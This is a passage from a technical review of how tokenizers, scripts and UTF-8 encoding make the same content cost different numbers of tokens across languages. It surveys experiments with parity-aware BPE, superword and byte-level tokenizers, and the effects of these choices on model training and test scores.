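Aceves and Evans also calculated density per character, which avoids the problem with spaces. In the data that Lupyan and colleagues reanalysed, the per-character measure correlated at −0.60 with the number of words and at 0.77 with the word-based measure. So the two measures partly agree on which languages are dense, but the size of the differences depends heavily on the unit.

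Koplenig's criticism is a bigger problem for another of the study's findings, that words in denser languages are also closer to each other in meaning. In the New Testament translations, the correlation between density and closeness in meaning fell from 0.71 to −0.23 once he held the number of words constant.

### Bytes for the same text

In *A Bit of a Problem*, Arnett and colleagues calculated byte premiums for 1,155 languages. For 188 of them, they used NLLB, a dataset of translated sentence pairs, and averaged the byte ratio over up to 100,000 pairs for each of 2,656 language combinations. They then fitted one premium per language, so that dividing any two premiums gives roughly the measured ratio between those languages. For the other languages, they used FLORES-200 or Bible translations. The premiums range from below 0.75 to above 5.

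A gigabyte of text therefore holds different amounts of content in different languages. The table gives some of the NLLB premiums and, for each language, how much English text would hold the same content as one gigabyte.

| Language | Bytes per letter | Byte premium | English equivalent of 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1 (2 with an accent) | 1.08 | 920 MB |
| Korean | 3 | 1.29 | 770 MB |
| Amharic | 3 | 1.72 | 580 MB |
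| Russian | 2 | 1.82 | 550 MB |
| Hindi | 3 | 2.37 | 420 MB |
| Malayalam | 3 | 2.89 | 350 MB |

One gigabyte of Korean text contains more than twice as much content as one gigabyte of Malayalam text. Arnett and colleagues tested whether correcting for this helps predict how well ten multilingual models do in different languages. The corrected data shares predicted test scores slightly better than the uncorrected ones, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

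Some of the individual premiums look wrong. Irish has a premium of 1.97 and Scottish Gaelic 0.99, although the languages are closely related and both use the Latin alphabet. Burmese has 5.10 and Shan 2.82. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, a later paper with the same first author, cites 3.51 for Burmese and 3.94 for Shan. These later values come from FLORES-200, where people translated every sentence. The most likely explanation is that some sentence pairs in NLLB are poorly matched.

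### Language, script and encoding

Three things determine how many bytes a text takes. The language determines how much its speakers have to spell out, the script determines how much of that fits into one character, and UTF-8 determines how many bytes the character takes. Since English takes almost exactly one byte per character, the byte premium is approximately

byte premium = (characters in the language / characters in English) × bytes per character.

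The number of characters reflects both language and script. CLEAR, the coalition behind *The Tokenizer Tax*, found that its most verbose language, Shan, was only 42% longer than English in characters. GPT-4's tokenizer, however, needed 15.05 times as many tokens for Shan as for English on FLORES-200. If the 42% also holds for those sentences, the token premium splits into

15.05 ≈ 1.42 × 2.77 × 3.82.

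The factor of 2.77 is the number of bytes per character (3.94 / 1.42), which is slightly under three because spaces take one byte. The factor of 3.82 comes from the tokenizer, whose vocabulary has long pieces for English and hardly any for Shan. On a logarithmic scale, text length accounts for about an eighth of the gap, UTF-8 for three eighths and the vocabulary for half.

Each Chinese character takes three bytes, but Chinese text uses few enough characters to make up for this. In an example from Castillo's *Japanese is the most expensive language in terms of input tokens*, the same article has 2,053 characters in English, 1,081 in Japanese and 707 in Chinese.

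How much information a character or byte carries depends on the script. The Korean character 강 (gang) combines the letters for g, a and ng and takes three bytes, while three Georgian letters are three characters and take nine bytes. What counts as a character also depends partly on Unicode. Tamil readers see two letters in the word வீடு ("house"), but Unicode encodes it as four characters, which take 12 bytes.

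Some languages are written in more than one script, so the scripts can be compared within the same language. Kashmiri's NLLB byte premium is 1.78 in the Arabic script and 42% higher, at 2.53, in Devanagari. Devanagari characters take three bytes and Arabic ones take two, which would account for a difference of up to 50%.

The effect of the encoding is the easiest to isolate, because a program can store the same characters in another encoding. Of the 24 bits in a three-byte UTF-8 character, 8 only mark where the character begins and continues. UTF-16, another standard encoding, stores the same character in two bytes, but it also uses two bytes for an English letter, which needs only one in UTF-8. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (Kim and Jung, 2026) combines the two, using UTF-16 only for characters that take three or four bytes in UTF-8. This shortened the text by 29% to 33% in all 39 FLORES-200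 languages written mostly in three-byte characters, and lengthened it in none. It would reduce Shan's byte premium from 3.94 to about 2.7.

Some of the cost of UTF-8 is avoidable and some isn't. Jang, Arnett and Blevins (2026), in *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?*, point out that the two-byte range has room for only 1,920 characters. Unicode has 20,992 Chinese characters in its main block and 11,172 Korean syllables, so neither script could fit. The Georgian and Tamil scripts would fit easily, and older encodings made for those languages store each character in a single byte. Their third byte in UTF-8 is a result of the order in which Unicode lists scripts. (When Jang and colleagues trained small models on different encodings, more compact ones helped in Chinese and Korean but made little difference in Georgian and Tamil.)

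The split also casts doubt on the Georgian byte premium of 4.34. A Georgian character takes at most three bytes, so the Georgian text would need at least 45% more characters than the English, a larger difference than CLEAR found for any language. In the corpus that Jang and colleagues used, Georgian averages roughly 2.6 bytes per character. If Georgian texts are about as long as English ones, the premium is closer to 2.6, and a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much information as 380 megabytes of English, not 230.

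### Whether translations hold the same information

Speakers have to specify different things in different languages, so a text and its translation don't hold strictly the same information, although all these comparisons assume they do. English speakers usually just say "uncle", while Chinese has separate words for a father's elder brother, a father's younger brother, a mother's brother, and the husbands of a father's and a mother's sister. A translator into Chinese has to pick one, and a translator into English usually drops the distinction. If all five were equally likely, the Chinese word would hold log₂ 5, or about 2.3, more bits than "uncle".

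When a language forces speakers to choose between two words, the choice adds no information if the context already settles it. Aceves and Evans give the example of "I play soccer, monopoly, and the violin". Spanish requires two verbs here, *jugar* for the games and *tocar* for the violin, but anyone who reads "violin" already knows which kind of playing is meant.

Burkert and colleagues built the translation part of their M-GATE benchmark around details that translations often lose. Of its 100 English sentences, 26 depend on things like irony, hedging or who a pronoun refers to, and 12 on exact references such as a number, a date or the side of the family a relative belongs to. They chose these sentences to be difficult for language models, so we can't use the benchmark to estimate how often professional translators lose such details in ordinary text.

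Several results suggest that the differences are small overall. Aceves and Evans compared density with the number of distinctions a language's grammar requires, such as levels of politeness in pronouns or how long ago something happened. The correlation across 380 observations was −0.04. This is weak evidence because their measure closely follows the word count.

The speech study provides a better test of whether translations hold equal information. Coupé and colleagues compared the information per syllable, estimated from unrelated texts, with the number of syllables in each language's versions of the 15 translated texts. If translations hold equal information, a language with twice as many bits per syllable should need half as many syllables. The correlation between bits per syllable and the compactness of the translations was 0.91, which is close to what equal information would produce,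 although it comes from only 17 languages and carefully supervised translations.

A compression program shortens a text by removing what it can predict, so an ideal one would reduce two texts with equal information to about the same size. When Arnett and colleagues compressed the FLORES-200 texts with gzip, a byte premium of 4.0 fell to about 1.7, so most of the additional bytes were predictable. Gzip mainly looks for repeated strings and has no model of any language, so a better predictor would probably reduce the gap further.

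If a passage holds 100 bits of information, specifying which kind of uncle is meant adds 2.3 bits, or about 2%. Even several such details couldn't explain a token premium of 3 or more. When the premium is close to 1, as it is for Chinese under some tokenizers, the translation can affect it as much as the tokenizer does.

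## Experiments that retrain tokenizers

Commercial tokenizers differ in training text, vocabulary size and splitting rules, so token counts alone can't show which of these causes a premium. Several research groups have therefore built their own tokenizers and changed one thing at a time.

### One tokenizer per language

Training data is the most obvious possible cause of these differences, because English dominates the text that most tokenizers are trained on. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett and colleagues removed that imbalance by using 300 MB of text for every language, which was all that was available for the language with the least data. They trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on a single language, with the same set of vocabulary sizes for every language (8,192 to 262,144 entries in the main experiments). They then counted the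 tokens each tokenizer used for its own language's version of FLORES-200.

The counts still differed widely, so unequal training data isn't the whole cause of premiums. Matching the languages' training text by content instead of bytes, which gives more text to languages with high byte premiums, had no detectable effect (p = 0.54). Unigram, an algorithm that starts from a large vocabulary and discards the least useful entries, also produced widely varying counts, which were slightly higher than BPE's.

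An experiment with multilingual tokenizers had a similar result. In *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary BPE on 30 languages, first with the unequal amounts of text found in a web corpus and then with equal amounts. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every language needs the same number of tokens. Twice the coefficient is the average gap between two randomly picked languages, as a share of the mean token count. With equal amounts of text, the coefficient fell only from 0.064 to 0.050, so the average gap shrank from about 13% to 10%.

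Languages in non-Latin scripts lose much of their disadvantage when each language has its own tokenizer. In the single-language experiment, Latin-script languages needed significantly more tokens than languages in Cyrillic or in the less common scripts. A higher byte premium was even associated with a slightly lower token count. Languages whose scripts use two or three bytes per character therefore seem to be at a disadvantage mainly when they have to compete for entries in a shared vocabulary.

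Arnett and colleagues looked for properties that predict a language's token count. With a vocabulary of 65,536 entries, the similarity between training and test text accounted for 24% of the variance between languages, the average length of the tokens used in the test text for 17%, and the proportion of spaces for 16%. These properties overlap, so together they accounted for only 30%.

Two of the three, token length and text similarity, come close to restating the token count. Longer tokens naturally go with lower counts. The similarity measure is the number of vocabulary entries that occur in both texts, divided by the vocabulary size. A tokenizer that cuts the test text into small, repeated pieces uses few distinct entries, so it will score low however similar the texts are. Spaces are part of how a language is written, so they are a better candidate for a cause.

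### Training text and vocabulary size

Arnett and colleagues tested whether similarity matters by retraining tokenizers on translated sentence pairs for seven languages with especially high token counts, including Khmer, Burmese, Maltese and Japanese. Token counts fell by about 1% on average (p = 0.02), and most of the reduction came from the tokenizers with the smallest vocabulary.

This is a weak test because it depends on the parallel text resembling the test sentences more closely than the original training text did. The paper describes the measured similarity as higher, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.119). If similarity didn't increase, the small effect can't rule it out as a cause.

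A larger vocabulary lowered token counts but didn't significantly narrow the differences between languages. Altıntaş and Raffel (*MoTo*, 2026) found the same with tokenizers for about 20 widely used languages. When they enlarged a shared BPE vocabulary from 128,000 to 323,000 entries, the average sentence shrank from 33.7 to 29.8 tokens, but the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, rose slightly from 0.047 to 0.050.

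The exception is a tokenizer with extremely unequal training text. *Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) compared tokenizers on English and ten languages used in Southeast Asia. The million training sentences included about 605,000 in English and 236 in Lao. Tripling the vocabulary from 45,000 to 135,000 entries reduced the Gini coefficient of ordinary BPE from 0.243 to 0.203, probably because the larger vocabulary had room for some entries from the rarer languages. The remaining inequality was still several times that in the other two multilingual experiments.

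Choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language did narrow the differences in token counts. Arnett and colleagues fitted a curve to each language's token counts at different vocabulary sizes, then used it to estimate the vocabulary size needed to reach a given token count. With a target of 56,000 tokens for the test text, the variance between languages was 85% lower than when every language had a vocabulary of 32,768 entries.

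Languages need different vocabulary sizes partly because some have more distinct characters to fit in. The number of distinct characters accounted for 13% of the variation in token counts with a vocabulary of 16,384 entries, and about 1% with 32,768.

Some of the improvement comes from making tokenization worse for efficient languages. At the vocabulary sizes considered, Telugu, Khmer and German can't all reach the same token count. The estimated spread was smallest at a target of 69,000 tokens, 23% above the target of 56,000. Languages that could use fewer tokens reach this target with a smaller vocabulary, so their users would need more tokens without any gain for speakers of Khmer.

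In a multilingual model, the equivalent is deciding how many entries of the shared vocabulary each language gets. Petrov and colleagues proposed combining single-language tokenizers that compress equally well. Arnett and colleagues warned that giving these tokenizers the same vocabulary size wouldn't make them compress equally well, and Altıntaş and Raffel's results support this warning. They trained a separate tokenizer with 8,000 entries for each of 21 languages, merged duplicate entries into one vocabulary, and selected the tokenizer according to the language of the input. The Gini coefficient was 0.045, almost the same as for a single BPE tokenizer trained on all the languages.

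### Merging across spaces

A tokenizer that can't merge across spaces needs at least one token per word. One FLORES-200 sentence about a new diagnostic chip has 43 words in English and 28 in Finnish. The English version therefore needs at least 43 tokens, while the Finnish one could in principle need little more than 28. This limit matters more as the vocabulary grows and more words become single tokens. The proportion of spaces accounted for 2% of the variation in token counts with a vocabulary of 16,384 entries and 25% with 262,144.

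Superword tokenizers remove the limit by allowing tokens to contain several words. Arnett and colleagues used SuperBPE, which fills most of the vocabulary in the usual way (90% in their experiments) and then learns merges across spaces. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) describes a method that joins words only if each is already a single token, as with "of" and "the". *SupraTok* (2025) reports that SuperBPE tokens held 15.5% more characters than ordinary BPE tokens on English text with a vocabulary of 100,000, and that its own variant's tokens held 17.5% more.

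Superword tokenizers had lower average token counts across languages than ordinary ones at all six vocabulary sizes tested, from 65,536 to 262,144 entries. Arnett and colleagues also report less variation between languages at every size, but their statistical tests support this only for the four smaller sizes. At 131,072 entries the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.12), and at 262,144 superword tokenizers showed more variation, though not significantly. Some training runs failed, so the tests compare superword tokenizers for 66 to 74 languages with ordinary ones for 97. The missing languages may account for part of the reported reduction in variation.

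Arnett and colleagues estimate that combining merges across spaces with fitted vocabulary sizes would bring nearly all languages to the same token count, at targets between 48,000 and 57,000 tokens. This is well below the 69,000 for ordinary BPE, so efficient languages would lose much less of their efficiency. The researchers didn't train these tokenizers to check the estimate.

They also did not train any language models with their tokenizers, so the experiments show what changes the number of tokens, but not whether a model learns as well from fewer, longer tokens.

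### Parity-aware BPE

Foroutan and colleagues changed the rule for choosing merges, because going by overall frequency favours the languages with the most text. Parity-aware BPE repeats four steps:

1. Encode a small parallel text with the merges learned so far and count the tokens in each language.
2. Select the language with the most tokens.
3. Find the most frequent pair in that language's training text.
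4. Merge this pair in the texts of all languages.

Suppose the parallel text currently takes 900 tokens in English, 1,100 in Turkish and 1,600 in Tamil. The algorithm chooses the next merges from Tamil text until Tamil takes fewer tokens than Turkish. It chooses a merge from English text only when English has the highest count, although merges chosen from other languages also shorten English text if they occur in it. This changes how the tokenizer learns its merges but not how it encodes new text.

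A language can remain the least compressed if further merges hardly shorten its text, for example when most of its words are already single tokens. One variant therefore limits how many of the last 100 merges can come from the same language. With 30 languages, the limit is about seven. A hybrid variant chooses the first half of the merges in the ordinary way, which also helps with material that has no translations, such as program code.

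In the experiment with 30 languages, unequal amounts of training text and a vocabulary of 128,000, Parity-aware BPE lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.064 to 0.011. This means the average gap between two languages fell from about 13% to 2%. Overall compression was only 1% worse. With 60 languages, the coefficient fell from 0.086 to 0.022, but compression was 6% worse.

The parallel text is essential. When Foroutan and colleagues measured compression in bytes per token on ordinary training text, the coefficient fell only to 0.059. By that measure, a language with three-byte characters can look well compressed because its tokens contain many bytes, so the algorithm doesn't select it.

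To see whether the new merges harm a model, they trained three models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with ordinary BPE and two with hybrid variants. They tested the models on up to 13 benchmarks in each of 22 languages. Compared with ordinary BPE, the simpler hybrid improved accuracy in 14 languages and reduced it in six, with a median change of +0.19 percentage points. The standard errors for individual languages ranged from 1.6 to 5.4 points, and in Bengali and Tamil the model with ordinary BPE did no better than guessing. This hybrid therefore did no visible harm, but there is little evidence that it helped.

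None of the three models used the basic version, which had the lowest Gini coefficient. Lee and colleagues did train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with it, but the results were less favourable. A model of the same size, trained on the same text with ordinary BPE, scored higher on all three English benchmarks, all three multilingual ones and translation in both directions. The gap on the multilingual benchmarks ranged from 0.1 to 2.3 points. About 90% of the training sentences were in English, so this was a difficult setting for a tokenizer that gives English fewer merges.

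### Which languages pay for parity

Equalizing token counts across languages doesn't necessarily reduce them for every language. Altıntaş and Raffel compared four approaches with vocabularies of roughly 120,000 to 128,000 entries. The table shows every token count as a multiple of the Llama 3.2 tokenizer's count for English, so the columns are comparable.

| Language | Llama 3.2 | Ordinary BPE, trained on all languages | Parity-aware BPE | One tokenizer per language |
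|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.31 | 1.22 |
| Indonesian | 1.55 | 1.06 | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| Chinese | 1.29 | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| Turkish | 1.42 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Spanish | 1.56 | 1.37 | 1.31 | 1.47 |
| Greek | 2.26 | 1.48 | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Gini coefficient, 20 languages | 0.082 | 0.047 | 0.011 | 0.045 |

Parity-aware BPE has by far the most even token counts across languages, but compared with ordinary BPE trained on the same languages, it raised the token count in 12 of 20 languages and lowered it in eight. Greek text took 7% fewer tokens, while Indonesian text took 25% more, so an Indonesian user who pays by the token would pay less with ordinary BPE. Most of the improvement over Llama 3.2 in languages other than English came from training on a better mix of text.

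All of these languages have plenty of text online, which leaves less to gain from parity. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the average premium for Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Thai fell from 2.18 with ordinary BPE to 1.22 with Parity-aware BPE, a much larger gain than for Greek. (Some of this reduction comes from a higher English count, as with any premium.)

Altıntaş and Raffel also found that splitting rules can matter a great deal. In their single-language tokenizers, Japanese text had a relative count of 2.10 with GPT-4's rule and 1.25 with rules written for Japanese. A French rule that keeps *l'école* ("the school") together, so that it can become a single token, reduced the French count by only about 3%.

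### Bytes, morphemes and patches

Reading single bytes, as ByT5 does, also avoids competition for vocabulary entries, but the byte premiums remain. On Altıntaş and Raffel's test sentences, the language that needed the most bytes used 2.38 times as many as the language that needed the fewest, a larger ratio than with Llama 3.2's tokenizer. Sentences also averaged 163 tokens, compared with 34 for ordinary BPE trained on all the languages.

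Some designs change how text is encoded as bytes. Arnett and colleagues describe an encoding by Land and Arnett (2025) that gives every Unicode character the same number of units. This removes the disadvantage of scripts that use three bytes per character, but languages still need different numbers of characters to express the same content.

MYTE (Morphology-Driven Byte Encoding) assigns short codes to morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. A separate program first learns a list of morphemes for each language, with 4,096 per language in the original design. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the original paper, MYTE shortened text in all 99 languages tested, from 1% in Vietnamese and Chinese to nearly 70% in Burmese. The highest premium fell from 3.5 under UTF-8 to 1.7. A language without a morpheme list would get little or no benefit.

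MAGNET keeps UTF-8 but groups the bytes before they reach the main part of the model. It uses a separate component for each script to predict where each group ends, so it can form longer groups in scripts with more bytes per character. Languages that share a script also share this component, so the design has no direct way to correct differences between, say, English and Yoruba.

The Byte Latent Transformer uses a small model to group bytes into patches, starting a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. The large main model then runs once per patch instead of once per byte, and a small decoder turns its output back into bytes. Its developers reported that this could halve the compute needed to generate text, compared with a model using Llama 3's tokenizer, without lowering performance.

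Lee and colleagues trained models with ordinary BPE and three of the alternatives on the same 203 GB of text. MYTE had 90,000 morphemes, both BPE tokenizers had vocabularies of the same size, and patches averaged 4.5 bytes. Training times are for eight Nvidia H200 chips.

| Design | Average premium | Gini coefficient | Tokens or patches in the training text | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
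| Ordinary BPE | 1.73 | 0.220 | 72 billion | 68 hours |
| Parity-aware BPE | 1.24 | 0.028 | 82 billion | 87 hours |
| MYTE | 1.23 | 0.086 | 269 billion | 300 hours |
| Byte Latent Transformer | 2.87 | 0.212 | 42 billion | 160 hours |

MYTE produced the best translations of the four and had about the same average premium as Parity-aware BPE, but it needed more than three times as many tokens and hours. The Byte Latent Transformer had the highest average premium, even though it has no vocabulary. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small model that sets the patch boundaries, which was trained on too little text in non-Latin scripts. If that model predicts Lao poorly, it starts new patches more often. The dominance of English in the training text therefore affects the patch boundaries instead of the vocabulary.

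### The price of a large vocabulary

Larger vocabularies reduce the number of tokens needed for text in most languages, but every entry adds parameters. A model stores a row of numbers for each token, and the length of the row equals the model's width. Many models have one table of these rows for input and another for output. Lee and colleagues' models have a width of 2,048, so a vocabulary of 90,000 tokens takes about 184 million parameters per table. Two tables would make up about a quarter of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A model of the same width that reads single bytes needs only about half a million parameters per table.

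Languages can share vocabulary entries for words or word pieces they have in common. Altıntaş and Raffel's 21 vocabularies of 8,000 entries each add up to 168,000 entries, but only 119,716 remained after they removed duplicates. Doubling each vocabulary to 16,000 entries increased the total without duplicates to 245,153 and reduced the average number of tokens per sentence by 10%.

The output table also affects speed. To choose each token, the model calculates a score for every entry in the vocabulary, which takes about 2 × vocabulary size × width operations. A larger vocabulary therefore increases the computation per token but reduces the number of tokens. In Foroutan and colleagues' experiment with 30 languages, doubling the vocabulary of ordinary BPE from 128,000 to 256,000 reduced the number of tokens by about 11%.

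The effect on compute depends on the model's size. In a model like Lee and colleagues', the doubling would add about 19% to the compute per token, so generating the same text would take about 6% more compute. In a model with 70 billion parameters and a width of 8,192, it would add about 1.5% per token, and the same text would take roughly 10% less compute. These estimates leave out attention and the time to read the larger tables from memory.

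If a token rarely appears in training, the model has little chance to learn what it stands for and may behave unpredictably when a user's text contains it. A developer who adds thousands of vocabulary entries for a low-resource language therefore needs enough text in that language to train them.

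## Experiments that train language models in different languages

A token count measures how much a model has to process, but not how much it learns. Languages with high premiums also tend to have little text online, so when a model does badly in Amharic, the cause could be the tokenizer or the shortage of text. Some researchers have separated the two causes by training models under controlled conditions. Others have compared the test scores of finished models, which requires no new training but does not separate the two causes.

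### Total bits on translated text

A model's loss is its average surprisal per token on text it hasn't seen, so losses in different languages aren't directly comparable. Suppose a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 40 in Turkish, and a model's loss is 4 bits per token in English and 2.2 in Turkish. Turkish looks easier because its loss is lower, but the whole sentence takes 88 bits in Turkish and 80 in English. Comparing the total bits for whole sentences in a parallel text avoids this problem.

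*Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues, 2018) used translated text to compare 21 languages. Some were harder to predict than others, and the researchers named complex inflection (the many forms a word can take) as a cause. Largely the same team extended the work to 69 languages from 13 families in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019), using translations of the Bible. They couldn't reproduce the link with inflection, and much simpler statistics of the text seemed to matter instead. They also found translated text no easier to model than text originally written in the language, which answers one objection to using translations.

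In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2025) found that models did perform worse in languages like Turkish, which string many endings onto a stem, than in languages like English. Tokenizers that split words in linguistically wrong places didn't explain the gap, and poor compression explained at most some of it. The gap shrank most when all languages had the same amount of training text, after correcting for byte premiums. By this account, models do worse in Turkish because they have usually had less Turkish text to learn from, not because the language is harder to learn.

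### The same English text in more or fewer tokens

Researchers can isolate the effect of additional tokens by dividing the same text into smaller pieces. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) did this in English in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, with 988 models based on the Byte Latent Transformer, whose patches serve as tokens. They could set the average patch size anywhere from 1 to 12 bytes. For each patch size and compute budget, they looked for the best balance between a larger model and more text.

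The table compares the best models at two budgets. The last two columns show how many more bits per byte of test text these models needed than the models with four-byte patches.

| Bytes per patch | Patches for the same text | Extra bits at 10²⁰ FLOP | Extra bits at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as many | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 2 times as many | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 4 | (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
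| 8 | half as many | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 12 | a third as many | 4.1% | 4.3% |

Interpolating between budgets suggests that the two-byte models needed about 18% more compute than the four-byte models to reach the same loss at the lower budget, and about 3% more at the higher one. The single-byte models needed 2.7 and 2.3 times as much compute as the four-byte models. If learning depended only on how much text a model processes, the two-byte models would have needed twice the compute and the single-byte models four times, in proportion to their number of patches.

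Some of the additional operations are therefore useful. With smaller patches, the best models were smaller and were trained on less text, but they performed more operations per byte. Limisiewicz and colleagues suspect this extra computation is what helps.

They also trained 320 models with more conventional tokenizers. Disabling 90% of a BPE vocabulary raised the token count by 23%, but the loss was only slightly higher than with the full vocabulary at every budget except the largest, where it was marginally lower. Splitting text into single characters produced 4.5 times as many tokens as BPE, and the models needed roughly six times the compute to reach the same loss. A moderate increase in token count may therefore have little effect on the compute needed, while splitting text into characters can raise it by more than the token count suggests.

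This helps to reconcile two earlier papers whose results seem to conflict. In *Tokenization Is More Than Compression*, Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues (2024) trained 64 English models, some with a tokenizer that always uses the fewest tokens its vocabulary allows, and found no link between fewer tokens and better test scores. In *Tokenizer Choice for LLM Training*, Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2024) reported that a poor tokenizer can raise training costs by up to 68%, a figure also cited in *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). But the 68% comes from using a tokenizer built for English on several European languages. For English itself, Ali and colleagues found that the choice of tokenizer hardly mattered at equal compute, according to *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026). On English text, English tokenizers mostly fall in the range where a few more or fewer tokens make little difference, but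 using an English vocabulary for other languages can produce token counts well outside that range.

### Other languages at equal compute

Limisiewicz and colleagues repeated the patch experiment with separate models for five other languages, at 10²⁰ FLOP each. They also inserted dummy bytes into English text, which doubled its length without adding information.

Multiplying a language's bits per byte by its byte premium gives the approximate number of bits for the same content. The last column shows what the token premium would be if each language used its best patch size.

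| Language | Byte premium | Bits per byte | Bits for the same content (English = 1) | Best bytes per patch | Resulting token premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 0.960 | 1.00 | 3.71 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.2 | 0.795 | 0.99 | 4.16 | 1.07 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 0.602 | 0.88 | 5.11 | 1.02 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 0.564 | 0.94 | 4.58 | 1.30 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 0.461 | 0.96 | 5.67 | 1.31 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 0.337 | 0.91 | 8.09 | 1.19 |
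| English with dummy bytes | 2.0 | 0.492 | 1.03 | 6.97 | 1.06 |

At equal compute, none of the five languages took more bits than English to encode the same amount of content. The test texts were ordinary web pages in each language, not translations, so the differences of up to 12% don't mean that Vietnamese is easier to model. Despite a byte premium of 2.6, the Hindi models still learned about as well as the English ones once their patches were large enough.

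The best patch sizes correspond to token premiums between 1.0 and 1.3, and many real tokenizers are far from this range. If an English token holds about five bytes, a Hindi token holds only about 2.7 bytes in GPT-4's tokenizer, which has a Hindi premium of 4.78. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, which has a Hindi premium of 1.57, a Hindi token holds about 8 bytes, close to the best value in the table.

All of this depends on having enough training text. At this budget, the best models used roughly 60 GB of text in English and 110 GB in Hindi. Arnett and colleagues had only 300 MB for one of their 97 languages.

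Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments for *ATLAS*. They trained separate models for six languages, including English, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. Additional compute lowered the loss at similar rates in all six, but the gains shrank for Hindi and Swahili once the models had gone through the available text many times. The web corpus had less than 0.3% as many tokens in these two languages as in English.

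Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on a single language needed more compute to reach the same loss when they used a multilingual vocabulary instead of one of the same size built for that language.

### Test scores of finished models

Comparing finished models takes much less compute than training new ones, and such comparisons usually find that models score lower in languages with more tokens per word. Lundin and colleagues tested 11 models on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in five subjects, professionally translated into 16 African languages. Accuracy in these languages averaged 30 percentage points below English. The researchers could compute tokens per word for ten of the models, and they fitted a line relating it to accuracy for each of those models in each subject. All 50 lines sloped downwards, but only 24 of the slopes were statistically significant, and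 only 12 were after correcting for the number of tests.

Accuracy falls as fertility (tokens per word) rises in all 50 tests, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the tests share the same languages and questions. If Swahili has more training text than Wolof, for example, that difference can tilt all 50 lines the same way. Fertility is also a poor measure for comparing languages because word length differs between them. The workshop version of *The Token Tax* (2026) states that fertility "reliably predicts" accuracy and that each additional token per word lowers it by 8 to 18 points. That range covers only the 12 slopes that survive the correction. Across all 50, the drop ranges from 0.2 to 18.5 points.

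DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from its V3 model and kept the vocabulary, so both need essentially the same tokens for a question. V3 averaged 54% in the African languages and R1 67%, while their English scores were 88% and 90%. In microeconomics, each additional token per word was associated with a drop of about 16 points for V3 and 9 for R1, though the slope for R1 wasn't significant. Further training removed a good part of whatever disadvantage the tokens cause, without changing the tokenizer.

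Chiu studied 24 tokenizers and 15 languages. Among 22 models with published English scores, no tokenizer measure predicted the scores after a correction for multiple tests. For seven models tested in 11 languages, several measures did, and the strongest was the share of a language's words that the tokenizer keeps whole. An increase of one standard deviation in this share was associated with a score 5.7 points higher. Fertility narrowly missed significance (p = 0.065), and its p-value rose to 0.14 when Chiu controlled for the number of Wikipedia articles in each language, a rough stand-in for the amount of training text.

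Chiu also compared five sizes of Qwen2.5, which all have the same tokenizer and training data. For every tenfold increase in parameters, scores rose by 34.9 points in English but only 25.8 in Hindi, and languages with more whole-word tokens generally gained more (rank correlation 0.91). The comparison controls for differences between models but not between languages, although Chiu calls it a controlled experiment. English has more whole-word tokens and more training text than Hindi at all five sizes, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The correlation was still 0.78 after the Wikipedia correction, but article counts may be a poor measure of the actual training mix.

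### One text in two spellings

In *The Script Tax*, Dixit and Dixit (2026) converted sentences from one writing system to another and ran both versions through two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R. Using the same sentences should remove the difference in training text between languages, although one writing system may still be more common online. They report that one version needed 3.4 times as many tokens, ran 16.5 times slower and took up to 47% more bits per character.

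The slowdown is far larger than the 3.4-fold increase in length. Dixit and Dixit attribute it to the compute for attention, which grows with the square of the text's length, but the square of 3.4 is only 11.6. Attention also accounts for only a small part of the total compute here. In a model like mBERT, where each token attends to the whole text in both directions, attention adds a fraction of about s/(6d) to the compute for the other operations, where s is the number of tokens and d is the model's width. With mBERT's width of 768 and its maximum of 512 tokens, that fraction is 11%. By this arithmetic, the longer version should run at most about 3.7 times slower.

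The rest of the slowdown must come from how the program ran. If it hid one token at a time and ran the model again for each, the number of runs would also grow with the length of the text, and the slowdown would be a factor of around 12. Padding or a shortage of memory could add to that. The paper doesn't specify the hardware or the batch size, so the factor of 16.5 is better treated as a result of one test setup than as the slowdown a script causes in general. The 3.4 is also slightly high, since the reported averages of tokens per word give ratios of 2.9 and 3.3.

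The 47% figure has different problems. It comes from XLM-R, whose loss rose from 12.19 to 17.94 bits per character, while mBERT's rose from 8.06 to 9.65. Picking blindly from XLM-R's roughly 250,000 vocabulary entries takes log₂ 250,000, or 17.9, bits, so a loss this high suggests that the model was hardly predicting the text at all. Part of the difference may also come from damaged text. When Dixit and Dixit converted sentences to the other spelling and back, the errors amounted to 31% of the characters.

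### Does doubling the tokens quadruple the cost?

Lundin and colleagues write that training on a language with twice as many tokens costs four times as much, because attention compares every token with every other. They estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B would cost $105 million on English, $420 million with twice as many tokens, and $2.6 billion with five times as many.

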